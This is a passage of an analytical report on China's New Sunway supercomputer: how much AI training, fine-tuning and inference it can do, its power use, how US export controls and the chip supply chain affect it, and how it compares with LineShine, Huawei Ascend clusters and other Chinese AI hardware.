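The machine is much closer to matching models from one or two generations ago. Epoch AI lists Llama-3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, among the models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, so the New Sunway could match that run within four months. A run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times larger, would take too long to be practical. Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and the institute projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

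The gap between the machines is just as large. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts SpaceXAI's Memphis data centre of that name at about 1.11 million H100 equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would do a month of the New Sunway's training in under two hours and a year's in less than a day. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use the site, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that a data centre is not necessarily used for a single run. But even a hundredth of Colossus 2 would train almost four times as fast as the whole New Sunway.

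Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, makes the same kind of comparison using 16-bit speeds. The largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs in a month, while the New Sunway would need eight months for one. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the ratio is still growing.

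### Power and energy

Nobody has officially published the New Sunway's power consumption. In *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* (2021), The Next Platform cited one anonymous source who said the machine drew 35 MW while running Linpack in March 2021 at 1.05 exaFLOP/s, out of a peak of 1.3 exaFLOP/s.

TaihuLight provides a check on the anonymous 35 MW figure. According to Lockwood's *Sunway TaihuLight*, it drew 15.371 MW on Linpack with 40,960 nodes. That is 375 watts per node, including each node's share of the network. A peak of 1.3 exaFLOP/s at FP64 implies about 94,000 New Sunway nodes, which would draw 372 watts each if the total were 35 MW. The anonymous figure therefore implies that a new node draws about the same power as an old one but has 4.5 times the peak speed. That is plausible for a chip made with a newer process, but the true figure could easily be higher.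 If all 107,000 nodes drew 375 watts, the total would be 40 MW.

Other supercomputers draw similar amounts of power. LineShine draws roughly 42 MW, according to Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs*. Frontier draws 21 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores*.

At 35 MW, the New Sunway would use about 25 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 30 days and 307 GWh in a year. The 38-day DeepSeek-V3 run would take 32 GWh, which would cost $3.2 million at an illustrative price of ten US cents per kilowatt-hour. A government or a large company could easily afford that. These estimates may be slightly high for the computers themselves, because training leaves the arithmetic units idle for much more of the time than Linpack does, but they probably leave out most of the cooling. For sites not run by the largest cloud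 companies, Epoch multiplies the computers' power by 1.4 by default, which would bring the total to 49 MW.

For the amount of training it can do, the New Sunway uses a great deal of electricity:

| Site | H100 equivalents | Power of the computers | Power per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Sunway | 2,500 to 3,000 | 35 MW (estimate) | 12 to 14 kW |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW |
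| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 kW |

The second row, a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own AI chips, comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). On hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, the DeepSeek-V3 run would use about 2 GWh instead of 32. The data centres' power figures are also estimates, based partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, and another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW. With that figure, Colossus 2's entry in the last column would be 1.1 kW, still less than a tenth of the New Sunway's.

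### Work other than pretraining

The two worked examples, the Chinchilla-sized model and DeepSeek-V3, cover only pretraining, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. A machine of this size may be more useful for the work that follows pretraining, especially if its owners start from a good model whose weights are public.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, is the easiest case. Adjusting a 70-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. One per cent of the New Sunway could do that in about 12 hours if it sustained 0.01 exaFLOP/s. The machine could run a hundred such jobs at once, and none would need to send much data across the slow links between supernodes.

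Reinforcement learning also suits the network fairly well. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Different supernodes could generate answers independently and would only need to exchange the scored answers and the updated weights. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. For a model with 37 billion active parameters and one trillion tokens of attempts, the total is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or three and a half days at 1 exaFLOP/s. Generation is much less efficient than training, however, because the model produces each answer one token at a time. If generation ran at a tenth of the training speed, the whole job would take 11 days.

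Inference (running a finished model for users) depends heavily on memory bandwidth, because the program has to read the model's weights again for every new token. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* discusses this limit for Chinese AI chips. The New Sunway's 96,000 processors can together read 29.5 petabytes per second from memory, about as much as 8,800 H100s, which is better than the machine's training speed would suggest.

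Each node has only a very small share of this bandwidth, which limits how fast it can serve each user. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so a node that reads memory at 240 GB/s can read the whole model 15 times a second and give each user at most 15 tokens per second. Each pass can serve several users. With 32 users on every node, the whole machine would produce about 46 million tokens per second, ignoring the extra memory traffic for each user's conversation.

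A 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit in one node at 16 bits. DeepSeek-V3 would need at least 14 nodes and would run faster on more. It would fit comfortably inside a supernode, so the machine could run 375 copies without sending tokens over the slow links. But the nodes would have to exchange small messages in every layer for every new token, and network delays could then matter more than arithmetic or memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index for comparing inference hardware that takes into account memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (listed in *Our latest work*).

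## Can export controls stop China from building such machines?

Export controls did not stop China from building the New Sunway, and they probably could not stop it from building another machine of the same size. They do more to limit how many advanced chips China can make and how efficient those chips are. These limits are a small obstacle to building one large supercomputer, but a serious one to matching the largest AI data centres of 2026.

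The most important controls are American. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. Its rules cover American products and many foreign ones that depend on American technology. How much these rules can hinder Sunway depends on which parts of the machine China can supply itself.

### How Chinese is the supply chain?

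A processor designed in China can make the whole machine look immune to sanctions, but a supercomputer needs much more than a processor design.

| Link | TaihuLight (2016) | New Sunway (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set and chip design | Chinese | Chinese |
| Design software | Probably American, unconfirmed | Probably American, unconfirmed |
| Chip fabrication | 28 nanometres, foundry unconfirmed | Probably 14 nanometres at a Chinese foundry, unconfirmed |
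| Memory chips | Probably foreign | Unclear |
| Network | Foreign technology | Chinese router chip, possibly with foreign roots |
| Chipmaking equipment | Mostly foreign | Mostly foreign |

The design is the most clearly Chinese link. *Shenwei-26010* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) describes the instruction set of TaihuLight's SW26010 (the basic commands the processor can carry out) as original. The Next Platform calls the chip family "inspired" by the Alpha 21164, an American processor from the 1990s. But Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500 list, asked the Wuxi centre about the chip and concluded that it is not an Alpha variant, according to The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China’s Chart-Topping New Supercomputer*. The dispute hardly matters for export controls, because Chinese engineers have the design and can change it without buying anything from abroad, wherever the ideas came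 from.

China is more vulnerable to controls on design software. Engineers need specialised programs to turn a chip design into a layout of billions of transistors. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the market along with Siemens EDA, which grew out of an American company. It is unclear which programs Sunway's designers use, but they probably needed some from these suppliers for a chip as complex as the SW26010-Pro. Losing access to updates would make it harder to design chips for newer manufacturing processes, but a foundry could still make more chips from a finished layout.

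The source of the New Sunway's memory is also uncertain. The machine has about 10 petabytes, or roughly ten million DDR4 chips of a common size. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron make most of the world's supply. The Chinese company CXMT started making DDR4 in 2019, so it could have supplied some. TaihuLight's memory almost certainly came from abroad, because China had no large maker of such chips in 2016. In any case, ordinary servers and PCs also use DDR4, so a determined buyer can get it from many sellers.

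The network shows the clearest move away from foreign suppliers. In 2016 Mellanox, an Israeli company that Nvidia later bought, announced that its technology connected TaihuLight's nearly 41,000 nodes, as insideHPC's *Mellanox Technology Accelerates the World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2016) reported. For the New Sunway, the designers at NRCPC describe a "self-developed network chipset" with their own router chip. The Next Platform's *The Nitty Gritty Of The Sunway Exascale System Network And Storage* suggests that NRCPC licensed Mellanox's InfiniBand technology and built on it. This is a guess, but each processor's four network ports run at 56 gigabits per second, the same speed as TaihuLight's InfiniBand adapters. InfiniBand ports of 200 gigabits per second were on the market by then, so avoiding foreign suppliers may have made the machine somewhat slower.

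China depends most on other countries for chipmaking equipment, so even chips made in Chinese factories are still largely made with foreign tools. The machines that print circuit patterns on silicon come mainly from ASML in the Netherlands. Much of the equipment for etching, depositing and inspecting the layers comes from American and Japanese companies.

### Who made the processors?

SMIC, China's largest foundry, probably made the SW26010-Pro on its 14-nanometre process, but this is an inference by trade analysts. A name such as "14 nanometres" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology. Newer generations fit more transistors into the same area and use less energy per operation.

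The older chip, the SW26010, is certain to use a 28-nanometre process. Hu and colleagues report this and give the chip's area as more than 500 square millimetres, but their summary names no foundry. The claim that the newer chip uses SMIC's 14-nanometre process goes back to The Next Platform's coverage in 2021, before the details of the processor were public. The site reasoned that this process had been in volume production since 2019 and that the next one was too new. It also predicted 520 cores, but the chip has 390. In 2022 and 2023 the site stated the 14-nanometre process as a fact, without a source. Its 2023 article cited a paper from Wuxi that confirmed the site's estimates of the machine's peak speed and clock rate, but did not say that the paper confirmed the process.

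The machine's reported power draw supports the inference. According to Hu and colleagues, the SW26010 has a peak efficiency of 10.56 gigaFLOP/s per watt at FP64. At that efficiency, an SW26010-Pro would draw about 1,300 watts, and the 94,000 nodes implied by the machine's reported peak would draw 123 MW. Even if the machine drew twice the 35 MW that the anonymous source gave, the chip would need a newer process than 28 nanometres.

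SMIC could also have made enough chips in time. A standard wafer, the silicon disc from which a foundry cuts its chips, has room for about 110 chips of 500 square millimetres. If the new chip is about that size and half of the chips work, making 107,000 processors would take about 2,000 wafers. A production line that makes 1,000 wafers a month would finish them in two months. SMIC had over a year between the start of volume production and the machine's reported Linpack run in March 2021.

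Neither calculation rules out a foreign foundry. TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest, had offered a similar process for years. A teardown, in which analysts open a chip and measure its structures, would be the best way to settle the question. In *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, Abt of the teardown company TechInsights reported finding 7-nanometre features in a Bitcoin-mining chip from SMIC, after earlier seeing the foundry at 14 nanometres. So SMIC certainly had a 14-nanometre process. But Sunway's supercomputer chips are much harder for analysts to get than phones and Bitcoin miners, which they can buy.

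What export controls can achieve depends partly on whether SMIC or TSMC made the SW26010-Pro. If SMIC made it, China can order more today. If TSMC did, China would first have to adapt the design to SMIC's process, which could take a year or more. SMIC seems the more likely manufacturer because independence from foreign suppliers was a main purpose of the Sunway programme.

### What the United States has restricted

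The first American measures were aimed at a rival machine, Tianhe-2, built by China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). It was then the world's fastest supercomputer and used Intel processors. Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades* reported a plan to raise its speed from about 33 to over 110 petaFLOP/s with new Intel chips. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply them. Intel confirmed to The Register (2015) that it had applied and the department had refused.

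In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security put NUDT and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explained that NUDT had built two Tianhe machines with American parts, and that the US government believed the machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities". Officials would review licence applications case by case. Neither the listing nor the reasons given for it applied to Sunway.

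In June 2019, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which develops Sunway processors, to its Entity List. According to the bureau's notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a research institute of the Chinese military owns it. The notice named the institute, NUDT and the computer maker Sugon as the three leaders of China's exascale programme. The bureau would now refuse licences for exports to the institute by default. Listed buyers can get around such rules, however. The notice reports that NUDT had been buying items under another name, using four addresses that were not on the list.

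In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security added seven more organisations to its Entity List, including the supercomputing centres in Wuxi and Jinan, the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center (also known as Shenwei Micro) and Sunway Microelectronics in Chengdu. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the reason as "their procurement of U.S.-origin items" for work that supported China's military. The notice does not identify the items or which organisations bought them, but it suggests that American officials thought Sunway's designers and operators still relied on some American products.

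The bureau listed the Wuxi centre and the two design organisations in April 2021, too late to stop the New Sunway. The machine was already working in March, if the anonymous report of a Linpack run that month is correct.

### The rules since October 2022

The Entity List restricts only organisations that officials have named. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security added rules that apply to a whole type of machine, whoever owns it. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment, and items for supercomputers in China.

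The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaFLOP/s at FP64, or 200 at FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (DLA Piper, 2022). That is about 1,180 cubic metres, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. The New Sunway qualifies easily, since eight of its about 105 cabinets would pass 100 petaFLOP/s. An exporter needs a licence for a wide range of products if it has "knowledge" that they will go into such a machine, directly or indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security also extended this control to more foreign-made items, so a company outside the United States may need an American licence too.

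A separate control on supercomputers is necessary because the limits on individual chips would miss a machine like this one. Since a revision in 2023, those limits have mainly used a score that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the width of its numbers in bits. The SW26010-Pro scores

55.3 × 16 ≈ 885

The main threshold is 4,800, and the lower thresholds for densely packed chips start at 1,600. An H100 scores almost 16,000. China could therefore build an exascale machine entirely from chips too slow to be covered by the limits on AI chips.

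The restrictions on manufacturing probably matter more to Sunway. They apply to factories in China that make logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, which covers the process SMIC probably used for the SW26010-Pro but not the 28-nanometre process. The equipment restrictions started on 7 October 2022, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). Five days later, new limits applied to Americans who help certain Chinese factories develop or make chips. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020.

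In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to affiliates of listed organisations, which would make it harder for Sunway's designers to buy through a subsidiary. The bureau suspended the change that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary can still buy some items that its listed parent cannot, unless another rule applies.

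The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using remote computing in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule has no direct effect on the New Sunway, but it may make Chinese developers more interested in domestic machines, because renting Nvidia chips abroad will be harder.

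The same rule makes it harder to use a foreign foundry. Foundries must already presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the new rule gives them fewer ways to show it when the chip's designer is not on an approved list. If Sunway's designers relied on TSMC in the past, or hoped to use it for a successor, using it now would be very difficult.

### What the controls leave alone

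Export controls cannot shut down a Sunway machine that already runs in China on Chinese-made processors. Controls on spare parts could shorten its life, but its operators can take parts from idle nodes and may be able to order new processors from SMIC.

A foundry that already owns its equipment can also keep using it without a licence, although it needs replacement parts and maintenance, some of which only the original supplier can easily provide. So far this has not stopped SMIC from advancing. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reports that measurements of a recent Huawei phone chip confirmed that SMIC made it with its N+3 process, which is more advanced than its 7-nanometre processes. A foundry that can make such chips should have little trouble making additional 14-nanometre ones.

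Export controls are most effective where China needs a continuing supply of something only a few foreign companies make, such as the newest lithography machines. They are much less effective for ordinary parts like DDR4 memory. An exporter may not know that a distributor's order will end up in a supercomputer, and buyers can hide this, as NUDT did by purchasing under another name.

### Why an older process can be enough

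A supercomputer divides its work among many processors, so its designers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. NRCPC did this. TaihuLight had 40,960 nodes, the published plan for its successor called for over 80,000, and the finished machine has more than 100,000.

The table shows what each machine needs per exaFLOP/s of peak FP64 speed. Frontier's figures come from Dongarra (2026), *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*.

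| Machine | Process of the main chips | Main chips per exaFLOP/s | Power per exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaihuLight | 28 nanometres | 327,000 | 123 MW |
| New Sunway | Probably 14 nanometres | 72,000 | 27 MW (estimate) |
| Frontier | 6 nanometres | 19,000 | 14.5 MW |

An exascale machine with TaihuLight's chips would have been extremely expensive to run. One with the SW26010-Pro needs about twice as much power as one with Frontier's chips. For a machine with a peak of 1.5 exaFLOP/s, the difference is about 19 MW, which costs about $16 million a year at ten US cents per kilowatt-hour. That is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that an exascale machine usually costs to build.

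Tom's Hardware noted in *Architecture of Chinese Exascale Supercomputer Proposed* that the designers had published a prediction of the machine's performance but not of its power consumption. The Next Platform argued that using Chinese-made parts mattered more to China than energy efficiency, and that the processors could be much cheaper than GPUs if enough of them came out of the factory working.

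More chips also mean more floor space, more cables and more failures. In AI training, using more chips spreads each model over more nodes, which then have to exchange more data. This partly explains BaGuaLu's low utilisation, so the New Sunway's old technology is a greater disadvantage in training than it appears from the table.

The approach stops working at the scale of the largest AI data centres. By Epoch AI's method of comparison, matching Colossus 2 would take around 40 million SW26010-Pros. Assuming the same chip size and yield as before, making them would require about 720,000 wafers, or six years' output from a line that makes 10,000 a month. The chips would also draw at least 13 GW, more than half the capacity of the Three Gorges Dam, the world's largest power station. China would use better chips for such a project, but it would still need a very large number of them, and limits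 on chipmaking equipment have the most effect when so many chips are needed.

### Did the controls backfire?

Some people argue that the controls pushed China into making its own technology. Tianhe-2 is the best example. NUDT had regularly bought American chips, but after the US refused to let Intel sell it more, it developed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. By 2018 NUDT had used the Matrix-2000 to upgrade Tianhe-2 to a peak of about 100 petaFLOP/s. The work also gave China a team with experience in making a replacement for American chips.

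The argument is weaker for Sunway. The first Sunway processor came out in 2006, and BlueLight was running on Sunway chips in 2011. TaihuLight topped the TOP500 list in June 2016, less than two years after the Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence. That is very little time to design a processor, make over 40,000 of them and build the machine, so the work had almost certainly begun earlier. The refusal may have brought Sunway more money and political support, but China wanted its own processors anyway.

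Later controls probably strengthened that policy. In May 2019 the Chinese government had NRCPC, NUDT and Sugon compete to design exascale machines from entirely separate sets of components, as The Next Platform reported. With three designs, a ban on one foreign part was less likely to stop the whole programme.

LineShine, which took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026, is evidence that the Entity List cannot keep China out of supercomputing. The Shenzhen centre that built it had been on the Entity List since April 2021, and Dongarra writes that development of the hardware began in 2023, after the supercomputer rule came into force. His figures imply about 52 gigaFLOP/s per watt on Linpack, slightly better than the 50 for El Capitan, the fastest American machine. But he notes that the processor's manufacturer and process are "not stated", so it is unclear whether China made it entirely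 without foreign help.

Supporters of the controls can point to delays and a limited supply of chips. The Tianhe-2 upgrade came about three years later than planned and fell slightly short of its target. China also lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, because the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell them there. Without them, SMIC has to make its newest chips in more steps, which raises costs and usually lowers the share of chips that work.

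The New Sunway shows what China could already do before the 2022 rules, but it is poor evidence that those rules worked. Its designers chose slow memory and an older process before the rules existed. The machine has not grown since 2021, but that may be because scientists did not need a larger one. Building another would take about 2,000 wafers on a process that SMIC has run since 2019, so controls could prevent a second New Sunway only if they stopped nearly all production at SMIC's existing factories.

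## Would China still choose Sunway processors for AI training in 2026?

China would probably not choose Sunway processors for a new AI training machine. Chinese developers now have accelerators, chips built mainly for the matrix arithmetic of AI, and each can do the work of several SW26010-Pros. Huawei has trained a language model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own accelerators. Engineers in the Sunway programme have also developed a separate card for AI. General-purpose supercomputers remain useful for science, but China now has a better one for that purpose than the New Sunway.

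### LineShine, a newer machine of the same kind

The better machine is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. TOP500 (2026) ranked it first in June, with 2.198 exaFLOP/s on Linpack, and again in November. Like the New Sunway, it has no GPUs. Its processor, the LX2, has 304 cores that use the Armv9 instruction set instead of Sunway's own. Morgan (2026) writes in *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* that the Shenzhen centre designed the chip with Huawei.

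The LX2's main advance is a matrix unit in every core. A vector unit multiplies two rows of numbers pair by pair, so two rows of eight FP64 numbers give eight products. A matrix unit multiplies each number in one row by every number in the other, so the same rows give 64. With an addition for each product, that makes 128 FLOP per clock cycle, the figure Lockwood lists for an LX2 core at FP64. A compute core of the SW26010-Pro does 16.

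At 16 bits, one LX2 peaks at 240 teraFLOP/s. LineShine's Linpack run used 13,789,440 cores, or 45,360 processors, which gives a combined 16-bit peak of

45,360 × 240 × 10^12 ≈ 10.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

That is almost twice the New Sunway's peak, from less than half as many processors. The full machine may be slightly larger, because the Linpack run used 22,680 nodes and Lockwood infers from a network diagram that there are 23,552, each with two processors.

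The LX2's memory is much faster than the SW26010-Pro's only for data that fits in its 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the processor's package. The HBM delivers 4 TB/s, 13 times as much as the SW26010-Pro's memory. But most of what a large training run has to store doesn't fit there and goes into 256 GB of ordinary DDR memory, measured at about 125 GB/s for each half of the chip, or 250 GB/s in total. That is hardly more than the 240 GB/s that the BaGuaLu team got from an SW26010-Pro, and the LX2 needs data faster because it can do over four times as much arithmetic per second.

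### What have people trained on LineShine?

The fastest published training test is by Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*. They trained a dense model with 6.3 billion parameters to reconstruct satellite images from extremely compressed versions, using what it had learned from years of earlier pictures of the same places. On 40,960 processors, training sustained 1.54 exaFLOP/s, or 15.7 per cent of the BF16 peak.

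This is 1.3 times BaGuaLu's best speed. The real gap is probably wider, because Zhang and colleagues counted only the arithmetic that the model needs, whereas BaGuaLu's hardware counters included all the arithmetic performed. But LineShine used a smaller share of its peak than BaGuaLu's 22 per cent, even though its model was dense and so didn't need to exchange tokens between experts.

Software was the main obstacle. On a single node, one training step at first took 51.3 seconds with the supplier's standard mathematics library. The team improved it in four stages:

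| Change | Time per step |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 51.3 s |
| Putting the right data in the fast memory | 26.3 s |
| New routines for the vector and matrix units | 7.7 s |
| Better communication | 6.1 s |
| Doing PyTorch's housekeeping in the background | 5.0 s |

The last change was necessary because PyTorch's developers have tuned it mostly for GPUs. On the LX2, tasks such as allocating memory and starting each operation took 24 per cent of the time, and the team cut this to 2 per cent. Where the data sits also matters, because a group of 38 cores can read its own HBM at 450 GB/s but HBM attached to the node's other processor at only 45 GB/s.

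Zhang and colleagues ran only 20 training steps for each speed test and averaged the last ten, so the result is not evidence that the machine can sustain a long run. When they continued training an existing model, 50 steps on the full machine reached a lower loss than 5,000 steps on four nodes. This is less impressive than it sounds because, if every node handled the same amount of data per step in both runs, the 50 large steps covered about 51 times as much data as the 5,000 small ones.

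*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes the other large AI project on LineShine, a model of the forces between atoms. Its developers fully trained only a 1.09-billion-parameter version and used an 11.5-billion-parameter version only to test speed. Neither project trained a language model, and there is no clear sign so far that anyone has trained a large one on LineShine.

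LineShine might be poorly suited to mixture-of-experts language models. Each node has 1.6 terabits per second of network bandwidth, about seven times as much as a New Sunway node. But Lockwood's best guess is that the network narrows by a factor of 7.67 towards the top, compared with 5.3 on the New Sunway. If that is right, LineShine's long-distance links carry only a little more than half as much data per unit of peak arithmetic as the New Sunway's. An all-to-all exchange across the whole machine would then be an even worse bottleneck than it was for BaGuaLu.

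The HPL-MxP benchmark shows LineShine's limits at low precision more directly. LineShine scored 7.92 exaFLOP/s in June and ranked fourth. El Capitan, which is slower on ordinary Linpack, scored 16.7 (Dongarra, 2026, *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory*). With lower precision, LineShine ran 3.6 times as fast as it did on Linpack, and El Capitan ran 9.6 times as fast. LineShine could not have gained much more, since its LX2 processors are only four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* concluded that LineShine is "not a world-leading AI training machine". Experts cited by The Express Tribune (2026) thought LineShine's first place in the TOP500 might reveal more about China's wish for self-sufficiency than about its position in AI.

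### A machine of similar size with accelerators

The developers of the atomic model also ran it on a second Chinese supercomputer, which they call the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). This allows an unusually direct comparison. CNIS has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 45,056 in total, almost the same as the number of processors in LineShine.

The next table gives peak figures for one chip of each kind. It also includes Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 GPU, with Dongarra's figures.

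| Chip | FP64, teraFLOP/s | FP16, teraFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth | FLOP per byte at FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW26010-Pro (New Sunway) | 14 | 55 | 0.3 TB/s | 180 |
| LX2 (LineShine) | 60 | 240 | 4 TB/s (HBM only) | 60 |
| CNIS accelerator | 33 | 470 | 1.8 TB/s | 261 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 22 TB/s | 182 |

All the accelerators in CNIS together have an FP16 peak of 21.2 exaFLOP/s. That is twice LineShine's and 3.6 times the New Sunway's.

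The last column shows that, at FP16, a program on the CNIS accelerator or on Rubin has to reuse each number at least as often as one on the SW26010-Pro, even though slow memory is the New Sunway's best-known weakness. Training can usually manage this because its matrices are large. The greater handicap for AI is each Sunway chip's low computing speed. It takes 8.5 SW26010-Pros to match one CNIS accelerator and 72 to match one Rubin. Using more chips also increases network traffic, which already limited BaGuaLu.

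LineShine was slightly faster in the atomic-model test, at 1.2 exaFLOP/s compared with 1.05 for CNIS. But the developers needed FP32 throughout to keep their physics accurate, and LineShine does relatively well in FP32. Its peak speed only doubles from FP32 to FP16, while CNIS's rises sevenfold, so a language model trained in 16 bits would probably run much faster on CNIS.

CNIS also needed less special software. On a GPU, PyTorch can send data in the background while the chip computes. Its CPU version can't, so the team wrote software to do this on LineShine. That software uses five of every 38 cores for communication instead of arithmetic. The team's improvements made training the largest model 2.9 times faster on CNIS and 5.0 times faster on LineShine, so the original code had wasted more of LineShine's capacity.

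The developers do not name the maker of the CNIS accelerators, but the software they used is compatible with ROCm, AMD's alternative to Nvidia's programming tools. That would fit the accelerators sold by Hygon, a Chinese chip designer with close ties to Sugon. Sugon, one of the three builders in China's exascale programme, has designed a cluster called the Sugon 8000 for more than 100,000 domestic cards. If each card were as fast as a CNIS accelerator, 100,000 of them would peak at 47 exaFLOP/s at FP16, about eight times the New Sunway's peak. The 100,000 is a design figure, though, and does not show that a cluster of that size is running or that anyone has trained a model on one.

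### Sunway's own AI card

Sunway's engineers have made a different chip for AI, which is perhaps the best evidence that they no longer see the SW26010-Pro as an AI chip. *SW-IntraCC* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Sunway accelerator card that plugs into an ordinary server. Two of the paper's authors work at NRCPC, the laboratory behind the Sunway supercomputers.

The card's processor follows the usual Sunway design, with a management core and groups of compute cores that each have their own local memory. It has four core groups of 32 compute cores instead of six groups of 64. Its two important additions are a grid of multiply-and-add units for matrix arithmetic and about 60 GB of HBM, 15 GB for each core group. Both make it more like other companies' AI accelerators.

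Zhao and colleagues describe training LLaMA-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 128 cards in 16 servers. They split the model's layers among the servers, and inside each card they split every layer among the four core groups. The groups therefore had to combine their results several times in every layer. Communication took more than 20 per cent of the training time.

The delay came mostly from overhead. The card used a standard method in which each core group passes data to its neighbour in three rounds. For an 8 MB exchange, moving the data takes about 20 microseconds per round, but starting the transfer, synchronising the groups and other delays add 45:

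3 × (20 + 45) = 195 microseconds, or 41 GB/s

The card's internal ring can carry 100 GB/s. In practice the team measured only 34.

To fix this, they set aside part of the HBM as memory that all four core groups can reach. Each group writes its data there, and the others read it after a single synchronisation. This raised the speed of the 8 MB exchange to 57 GB/s. The largest speedup was 2.15 times, for the 4 MB exchange. They also merged communication with the calculations before and after it, so that the cores could work while data was moving.

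These improvements are real but limited. If communication took 20 per cent of a training step and became 2.15 times faster, the whole step would be about 12 per cent faster. The team measured the gains on a single card, not in the 128-card training run. Their description is good evidence that the card can run a large language model's training program, but only weak evidence that anyone has used it to train a competitive model.

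It is unclear how many of these cards exist. The seller is probably Tecorigin, a company in Wuxi, because its accelerators use software with the same name, SDAA, as the card in the paper.

### A finished model on Huawei's chips

Huawei has much stronger evidence for its Ascend accelerators, which it calls NPUs. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of them. It reports that the finished model performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. That is Huawei's own assessment, but BaGuaLu has no results of this kind.

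Huawei's team first chose a model that would suit the hardware. They simulated about 10,000 designs and picked one with 61 layers that represents each token as 7,680 numbers. In the simulation, it trained nearly 15 per cent faster than a similar design with 66 layers. Ascend chips can do a lot of arithmetic relative to their memory and network bandwidth, so wide layers use them better than many narrow ones. BaGuaLu's very wide experts had the same advantage, but Huawei's team also kept enough layers for the model to be useful.

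At first, training reached an MFU of 18.9 per cent on about 4,000 NPUs. The team raised this to 30.0 per cent on 6,000 NPUs, partly by handling traffic between servers separately from traffic inside them and overlapping both with arithmetic. To save memory, they recalculated only selected intermediate results and moved others temporarily to the host computer. They also predicted which experts would be busy and moved experts between NPUs to even out the load, which BaGuaLu could not do because its experts were too big.

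The final speed was 1.46 million tokens per second. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V3, would take

14.8 × 10^12 ÷ (1.46 × 10^6) ≈ 10.1 million seconds, or 117 days

The New Sunway might need 38 to 76 days to train a model of roughly this size on as many tokens, which would make it faster on paper than Huawei's cluster. But it would use 96,000 processors, 16 times as many as Huawei's cluster, so each Ascend NPU does about five to ten times as much training as an SW26010-Pro in the same time. Huawei can also add more NPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre already has about 30 times the New Sunway's computing power.

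Reports in 2026 also linked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, to training on Huawei's newer Ascend 910C. This would be the strongest demonstration yet of a Chinese chip in AI if the chips did the full pretraining, but it would add little to what Pangu Ultra MoE has already shown if they did only fine-tuning, which takes far less computing power. Pangu is the safer evidence because the engineers who trained it have described the work in detail.

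### Which machine for which job?

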